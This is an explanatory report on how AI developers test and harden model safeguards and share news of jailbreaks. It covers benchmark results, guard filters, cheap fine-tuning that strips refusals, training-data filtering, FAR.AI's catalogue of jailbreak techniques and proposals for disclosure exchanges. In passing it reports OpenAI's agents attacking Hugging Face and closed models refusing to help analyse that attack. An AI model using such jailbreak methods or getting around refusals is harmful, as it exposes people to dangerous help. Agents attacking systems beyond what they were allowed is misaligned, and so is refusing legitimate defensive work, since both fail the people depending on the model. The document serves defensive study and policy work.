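DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the model's safety with that of other models on six public benchmarks, including HarmBench. Without an external filter, R1 responded safely to 35.0% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek blames R1's low score on requests that involve copyright, such as those for song lyrics.

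R1 did even worse in an early outside test, blocking none of 50 HarmBench prompts, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). If R1 handled 35% of such requests safely, the chance of no safe response to 50 random ones would be about one in two billion, so the two teams must have used different kinds of prompts, run the model differently or judged the answers differently. DeepSeek, for example, used GPT-4o as the judge because a smaller model had given unreliable results. Two developers can therefore use the same open benchmark and get scores that aren't comparable.

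Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory with little prospect of joining the Frontier Model Forum, used several open tools together. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests with Promptfoo, a free program that generates attack prompts and analyses the answers. The tests drew on HarmBench and CyberSecEval, which Meta first released with Llama Guard.

Moonshot compared K2 with three other open-weight models, and people reviewed the results. The table gives the share of tests about crime and weapons that each model passed. In the last two rows, the attacker either keeps rewriting the request or starts with a harmless one and escalates over several messages.

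| Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Base64 encoding | 97.0% | 89.4% | 84.9% | 98.5% |
| Prompt injection | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
| Repeated rewriting | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Gradual escalation | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

All four models handled plain requests well and did far worse when the attacker persisted. Moonshot's samples were small, with six prompts for each of eleven kinds of crime, or 66 per attack. K2's 57.6% under repeated rewriting therefore means 38 passes, and chance alone could move that figure by about 12 points either way. Chance could explain K2's lead over Qwen3 on that attack, but its lead over DeepSeek-V3 is too large for that.

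Moonshot reports these failures in its safety section but doesn't describe any fixes. A year later, British and American government testers examined a successor, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. Testing with open tools had not led to effective safeguards against hacking, although Moonshot may not have wanted K3 to refuse such work.

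Other developers test more widely. *K2-V2* (2025), about an unrelated model with a similar name, describes tests with about 200 prompts from each of 72 safety datasets. The model responded safely more than 95% of the time in most categories. But using many datasets does not guarantee a hard test, as Moonshot's results for plain requests show.

Outsiders also run free tools on other companies' models. In February 2026 AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, recorded a test of a version of Kimi K2 using garak, NVIDIA's free scanner. The scanner disguised harmful requests, and K2 passed 3 of 60 checks by one measure and 4 of 60 by another. Both measures appear to be based on signs of refusal, so a failed check does not prove that K2 gave useful help. But the entry names the model, the company hosting it and the type of attack, which is more than MLCommons revealed about its 39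 anonymous systems.

### A filter that does not come with the download

People who use R1 through DeepSeek's own service also get a filter. A program compares the user's question with a list of risky words. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks the answer against eleven written safety rules. The service can then withdraw the answer.

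DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions about sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal.

| System | Unsafe, plain question | Refused, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
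| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

With the filter, R1 was about 20 times less likely to give an unsafe answer to a jailbreak. But it also refused more than a quarter of the plain questions, many of which it could have answered carefully. The jailbreaks were fixed templates, so the result does not show how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapts. A question that contains none of the listed words never reaches V3, which would suit people doing ordinary tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

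Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the first row of the table. *DeepSeek-R1* states this and advises developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar filter. It also includes the full instruction given to V3, with the eleven rules. The start-up with the tutoring app could adapt that instruction in an afternoon and give it to any capable open-weight model.

Not every host follows such advice. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and through another company that served the official weights without one. Customers could have chosen either. The audit cannot isolate the filter's effect, because K3 also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other.

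None of these developers and testers counts how many deployments of open-weight models run a guard. Such a count would be hard to make, since people can run a downloaded model on private computers without telling anyone. Download figures for guard models would not provide the count either, because some people download a guard to study or attack it.

### Removing the refusals

A guard model is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the main model can leave it out. The only remaining obstacle is the main model's trained tendency to refuse, which further training can remove.

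In 2026, Yong and colleagues measured the cost of removing refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a short digest of their evaluation, one tester needed less than $500 of computing power and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusal rate from 100% to 5%, and the model kept its main abilities. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that the requests came from HarmBench.

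Developers can remove a model's protection by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal calculations. When they fine-tuned the protected model on ordinary text unrelated to biology, the protection quickly stopped working. If the start-up fine-tunes its main model on lesson plans, it should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

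### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and Oxford, tested a protection that is harder to remove. They deleted texts about potentially dangerous biology from a model's training data before training it, so that it would never learn the material. A jailbreak or a little further training can undo a refusal, but neither can bring out knowledge the model does not have.

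They needed a way to find such texts among hundreds of millions of documents. Li and colleagues had published a collection of 24,453 biology documents to go with WMDP, their test of weapons-related knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from it. The filter then worked in two steps:

- A program searched every document for the terms. It let through any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the data.
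- A small classifier could read the rest and let the harmless ones through. Specialists had labelled some of its training examples.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more terms. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training, which reduced the share of documents deleted at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

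The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and one with unfiltered data. They then tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, after removing those that a model could answer by guesswork. In the original test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, which does not show the possible answers side by side. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not drop noticeably.

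The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on WMDP's biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, but the models remained resistant. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps.

This attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour each. An attacker could easily afford more. O'Brien and colleagues admit this and argue that good training material is the bigger obstacle. Even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to produce, and an attacker who wanted to teach a model about real weapons would need better documents and the expertise to choose them.

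However, the filter has a serious gap. When the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its training left out. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Someone who can already find the right passage may need the model less, though.

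The models were also small and weak, and the team never trained them to hold a conversation. It is still unknown whether filtering works as well in a model hundreds of times larger.

Filtering is attractive to a developer who receives no private warnings because it does not require knowing the latest jailbreak. The spreadsheet trick cannot extract a procedure that the model never learned. The filter does require knowledge of threats, but of a kind that Li and colleagues had already made available to researchers who register.

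However, only a company that trains a model from scratch can use the method, so the start-up would have to choose a model whose developer had already filtered the data. Filtering would also do little to prevent abuse or encouragement of self-harm, because a model needs no rare facts to produce either. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic text, were not consistently harder to misuse after fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, and that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

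### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a version of this idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. The company had noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the ability to security material in the general data used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

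The company measured the effect on its own collection of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
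|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and an attacker who wants a slightly stronger model can download DeepSeek's.

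Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, whereas finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as fixing one. Moonshot also made its cuts late, in a model that had already learned a lot from K3's training. The published comparison does not include a fine-tuning attack, so it is unclear how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points.

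According to Maier, Moonshot wants to avoid releasing weights that push the limits of what any AI model can do in hacking. It did not aim to make the model harmless, but it says the model is still weaker at hacking than closed models that came out three months earlier or more. In Moonshot's view, open models also help defenders, such as those who check old code that rarely gets a security review. Staying behind closed models is a reasonable way to limit the extra danger from a single release, but it gives much less protection if those models keep improving quickly, because the permitted level of skill rises with them.

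Moonshot published what it removed, how it measured the effect and how little the score fell. Other developers planning the same cuts can learn, without repeating the experiment, that removing security data late in training will not be enough.

### Known attacks that still work

A shortage of private warnings cannot explain every weak safeguard, since FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini cheaply in July 2026 although Google is party to the exchange. The full report on that test shows how familiar the attacks were. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how they assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums:

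- 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document.
- 21 strengthen an attack, for example with an invented conversation in which the model has already complied.
- 17 disguise the request, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 are follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail.

These techniques can form more than 100 million attacks. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. Their 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked for more than three quarters of the requests in at least one of these fields.

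| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost of a reliable jailbreak therefore varied more than two hundredfold. An experienced attacker would need less luck than these prices suggest, since 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. The automated judges missed about 24% of successful answers and counted about 2% of failed ones as successful, so the figures for the two weaker models are more likely too low than too high.

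In one of the 67 techniques, the user shows the model an excerpt from an invented technical manual and asks it to fill in the missing parts of a later chapter. The spreadsheet trick works similarly. A company that had trained its safeguards on many kinds of unfinished documents might have blocked the spreadsheet before anyone reported it.

FAR.AI's minimum standard requires that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets dangerous help from a model. Timm and colleagues say publicly described defences are enough to meet it, so neither secrecy nor a lack of money convincingly explains Google's result.

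Because the test used known techniques, though, public information could have helped prevent nearly every failure it found. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can work better against strong safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI may have learned something from the private exchange that helped their models resist the attacks.

There is some evidence that companies use news of particular attacks. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. But blocking a prompt does not necessarily block other prompts that use the same idea. A private warning would have the same limit if its recipients only added the sixty spreadsheet prompts to a blocklist.

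Developers outside the exchange can also make progress. The company behind Grok does not belong to the Forum. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 was as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. The test does not show what caused the improvement in biology.

### What a small developer can afford

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls weak security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair to a company of Google's size but less so to one with three engineers. The strongest safeguards in the test took more than a year of steady investment. A small developer can read about all of them but may not have the staff to build them, or to keep false alarms low enough for customers to tolerate.

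The start-up can still follow some of FAR.AI's recommendations. It can use open guards as independent filters on its model's inputs and outputs. Their accuracy is uneven, but they are better than having no filter. Because it runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can also have a filter read the model's written reasoning before the student sees an answer. It can use PyRIT to test its safeguards against combinations of known attacks, since many safeguards fail only when an attacker uses several techniques together.

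Two other recommendations are harder to follow. To monitor the model's internal calculations, the start-up needs access to the model's weights, which it has, and someone who can train a detector on those calculations. Teaching the main model to put its developer's instructions ahead of the user's requires more training, which could weaken other safeguards.

FAR.AI tested only closed models, so a start-up with an open-weight model cannot assume that the same defences would protect it as well. The start-up's filters also would not stop someone who runs the main model elsewhere. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their test and sample answers for the judges.

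Missing information is probably not the start-up's main problem yet. An engineer with a free week would do more good by installing a guard, using it to check both questions and answers, and testing the result against old jailbreaks than by reading confidential reports of new jailbreaks. Moonshot, by contrast, trains its own models, has the staff to test them and can change what they learn, so it could use a private warning almost as well as a Forum member could.

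## Could open tools carry warnings faster?

Moonshot could act on a warning about a new jailbreak within days, but the warning may take months to reach it through open tools. Cybersecurity has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program has to alert the company that can repair it, and eventually the program's users, without giving criminals time to exploit it.

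### How news of a software flaw spreads

Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately to the program's maker and agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the maker prepares a fix. The embargo traditionally lasts a few months, and the researcher may still warn other affected companies in confidence (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026). Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has passed such reports to every affected maker, arranged the embargo and published an advisory after the fix, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

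Public flaws get a number in a free catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone uses the same name for them. CVE-2026-41103, for example, is a flaw in a Microsoft plugin for signing in to the office programs Jira and Confluence. It may let an attacker gain more privileges than they should have. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-05-12* (2026) includes two rules for detecting attacks on this flaw with Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of intrusion.

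Talos, Cisco's security research team, can start work on such rules before the public announcement. According to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Advisories*, Microsoft gives the team early details of flaws through a programme for makers of security products. Snort's users can then get protection without seeing the confidential details.

Under Cisco's *Snort Subscriber Rules License Agreement (v. 3.1)*, paying subscribers receive new rules promptly, and registered users who pay nothing receive them 30 days later. On that schedule, free users would have received the rules of 12 May on 11 June. Changes to existing rules reach both groups at once, but Cisco never gives free users a portion called the "Limited Ruleset". Snort said in a notice that a restriction of this kind was due to a new source of rules, so the source may have set conditions.

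The 30-day delay does limited harm because software makers normally offer repairs to every customer, so a small business without a subscription can still update the plugin. But the start-up with the tutoring app may have no repaired model to install, so a 30-day wait for a new guard could leave it unprotected against the attack.

### Four designs for AI

The table rates four possible designs by the tests for a good warning.

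| Design | Carries the finding? | Speed | Reach | Can a small developer act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of policies and attacks | Yes | Days | Anyone | Yes, with suitable software |
| Publication after a deadline | Mostly | Months | Anyone | Only with a capable engineer |
| Free access for vetted organisations | Yes | Days | Approved applicants | Sometimes |
| Guard update before the description | Not at first | Weeks | Anyone who installs it | Yes |

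A feed would work much like Snort's rules. Soon after learning of the spreadsheet attack, its publisher would add a sentence for guards that read a written policy, a pattern for LlamaFirewall and a few prompts for testing. The start-up's server could download all this overnight, and nobody would have to retrain a model.

However, the publisher would have to test every entry on ordinary messages. A rule that wrongly flags one message in a thousand would block ten of the tutoring app's 10,000 messages a day, and a hundred such rules could block a thousand. Attackers could also subscribe, and would learn the trick and the wording to avoid. A feed is therefore better suited to attacks already in circulation than to those known only to a tester.

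A publication deadline would help most with findings that companies now keep secret indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must agree not to disclose their findings without permission, and at Anthropic this applies even to jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

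Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 is closer to normal practice in cybersecurity. Anyone may submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

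Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would notify all affected AI companies of a flaw at once, give them a limited time to fix it and then help the researcher publish. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed a similar centre and a standard report form. FLARE-AI, a free tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

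Moonshot might hear from such a clearing house during the embargo if someone had tried the jailbreak on its model. The start-up probably would not, since nobody would have tested its app. Even after the deadline, it might get only a general description, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep the full prompts secret. An engineer who learned that spreadsheets can get harmful requests past safeguards could write her own test prompts in a day. But an attacker could do the same, so every unrepaired model would be at risk after the deadline.

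Giving vetted organisations free access would let some outsiders read the whole report during the embargo. Microsoft shares information about flaws with Talos in this way, and OpenAI already vets applicants for its child-safety classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's planned pilot could grow into a similar scheme. But vetting takes staff time, and many small companies would fail it or never apply.

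Secrets also become harder to keep as more people know them. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a warning, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients but 70% with 120. The organisers could keep the group small by telling only those who can build a defence for everyone else.

Releasing a guard update before the attack's description would protect developers sooner. The company with the spreadsheet report would give the sixty prompts to a few publishers of open guards, who would retrain their models and release new versions. The description would follow some weeks later. The start-up would be protected in the meantime, but it would have no reason to search its old logs until it read the description.

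The publishers would have to release updates much more often than Meta has. If they released updates monthly and took two weeks to prepare each one, the formula used for Llama Guard would give an average wait of one month, or two months if free users also had a 30-day delay like Snort's. The estimate for Meta's nine-month interval was seven and a half months. Subscriptions for early access might pay for the monthly retraining and testing.

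If each update protects against many attacks, attackers might find it harder to learn a new one by comparing versions. The publisher should still describe the new attack soon after the update, because attackers could otherwise work it out while honest developers remained unaware of it.

### Where the comparison fails

When Microsoft fixes the faulty code in a plugin, customers who install the new version no longer have the flaw. A jailbreak, however, often exploits something the model is supposed to do well. The spreadsheet trick works partly because the model is good at completing documents, which is also why teachers use it to draft worksheets. Training the model to refuse one template may do little against the next.

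Google says it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. There is evidence for both views, since a company can sometimes block a known technique quickly and still be vulnerable to the next one. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 technique within weeks, but DARWIN-Guard missed many attacks of kinds it had not seen.

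Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accounts for this difference when it reports flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classes a finding as a security vulnerability only if a feasible technical fix exists, people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, and attackers could soon use it to do real harm. Transluce warns the developer about these vulnerabilities before telling the public. Only a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards qualify, such as universal jailbreaks, and the policy treats most others as behavioural flaws.

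Open-weight models fit the cybersecurity model even less well. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak developed for its predecessor. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), the jailbreak worked unchanged, and attackers with little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested. Publication had evidently not led to an effective fix. A later fix would also not protect copies that people had already downloaded.

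The comparison works better for guard models, because Snort also recognises attacks without repairing the plugin they target. Snort's users expect to need new rules for as long as they run it. A developer who thinks of a guard in this way would expect Llama Guard 4 to need updates after it is installed.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and other technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026) reports that the members also opposed calls to restrict access to open models. *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that by 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including founders such as Hugging Face, IBM and Cloudflare and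 newer members such as Visa, Intel and Capital One. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. They could share their own findings with the alliance, but the Forum's list of permitted uses does not include passing on another member's warning.

On 4 August, participants published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which helps the industry learn from them. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would then notify those affected, look for recurring failures and recommend protections. It might also publish tests, detection rules and policies that software can read, which together could form the kind of feed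 the start-up needs.

The draft has specific deadlines, which Cybersecurity Dive lists:

- 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- Four business days to report an incident to the exchange
- 30 days to publish a preliminary report, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints"

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these deadlines could help. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on Saturday 27 June. If OpenAI had reported it within four business days, the exchange would have received the report by 2 July, nine days before the break-in began. But OpenAI was not a member, and its staff had not understood what the alert meant.

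SAFE's draft rules would have made less difference later. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day, sooner than the rules would have required it to tell the exchange. Its detailed report took 37 days, a week longer than the rules would allow for a preliminary report.

It is less clear whether SAFE would cover the spreadsheet attack. A jailbreak that a tester finds in a laboratory may not count as an incident or a near miss. The report in the example would have a better chance of qualifying because three customer accounts had already used the trick.

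Members have contributed a good deal of software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists existing tools, including the company's own garak scanner and Microsoft's PyRIT, and newer releases such as Mistral's Shieldstral. Microsoft's RAMPART could be especially useful for warnings because it turns real incidents and red-team findings into tests that developers can rerun whenever their software changes. Uber contributed parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's actions from prompt to result, which could help developers search old records for an attack.

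Most of these contributions are programs and models, and developers would still have to supply them with threat knowledge. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There is no public record of the exchange handling an incident.

The alliance is easier to join than the Forum. It invites companies, researchers and governments, and its site does not list the ability to develop frontier models as a requirement. It also moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation in September, so that no single company would run it. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support Akrites, another of the foundation's projects, which coordinates repairs and disclosure for flaws in open-source software. These companies therefore accept shared disclosure for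 ordinary software, though they have stayed out of the alliance.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Companies that share jailbreaks also need a way to flag which ones are urgent. In November the Frontier Model Forum published a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Ferreira reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

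Anthropic's earlier draft, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, explains how such a rating works. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four properties:

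- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find the technique

Suppose the spreadsheet trick gets a model to write exploits that no other available tool can produce. The trick would score high on capability gain. It would also score high on breadth if the template worked for many kinds of attack, and on ease of weaponisation if users only had to fill in a few cells. It would score zero for discoverability if the tester kept it confidential. The total sets a minimum level. Raters can go above it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but not below it.

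If other widely available tools could later write the same exploits, the capability gain would fall to zero. Scoring would then stop, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even if it worked as well as before.

This makes sense for deciding what a government should worry about. It is less helpful to the start-up, whose open-weight model probably offers attackers little they cannot get elsewhere. A jailbreak could turn the tutoring agent against its own users and still get a low rating. The scale also ignores self-harm and other subjects unrelated to hacking.

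0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* offers a public formula that measures something closer to what an outside developer needs to know. 0DIN, a programme that collects AI vulnerabilities from researchers, scores a jailbreak on the share of AI companies affected (weighted 25%), the share of models affected (15%), how many harmful subjects it works for (30%) and the quality of the answers it produces (30%). In the worked example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an average answer quality of 80%. These results contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, for a score of 6.95 out of 10.

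If one of the three companies repaired its two affected models, the score would drop only to 6.15. The start-up could therefore infer from a high score that its own model might well be vulnerable too. But the formula does not account for how much harm the answers could do, which is the main focus of Anthropic's draft.

Anyone can read both methods, but there is no known public list of jailbreaks with the Forum's ratings. Anthropic designed its draft mainly to help AI companies and governments discuss risks in consistent terms. In software security, a CVE record identifies the flaw and the affected product, and often comes with a CVSS score. The start-up could use a similar record for jailbreaks to decide whether to test its app that afternoon, but a rating that didn't name a technique or model would not give it anything to test.

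### Wide release or a trusted circle

Supporters of wide release can quote Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards, which cites the security community's long-held view that publishing flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic was referring to software flaws, but the alliance makes a similar case for AI, saying that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, which had to use an open-weight model to analyse the July attack because closed models refused.

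The best reason to keep warnings within a trusted circle is that nobody can withdraw a published jailbreak, and there may be no defence when it comes out. If someone posted a powerful jailbreak for weapons questions on social media, others could use it to collect dangerous information before any company had fixed its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks to get help with weapons and planning attacks. Such groups would presumably read a public feed to find new jailbreaks.

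Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation more than it protects the public, a criticism Barton-Cooper and Gleave make of current secrecy agreements. They want the Forum to publish how much its members use their channel. Without such figures, outsiders have to trust that companies use the secret period to fix problems.

In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. SAFE's reports would start out confidential, and Anthropic eventually lets researchers publish Fable 5 jailbreaks. They still disagree, mostly about who should hear of a jailbreak while it is secret and how long it should stay secret.

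Secrecy is useful only while someone is building a defence or while no defence exists. If open guards can be trained to block the spreadsheet trick, a few weeks should be enough to release an update and then publish the description. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon and gets past every available guard may have to stay secret much longer. There is a strong argument for telling Moonshot and other makers of open-weight models about such a jailbreak early, because they cannot recall a model after release.
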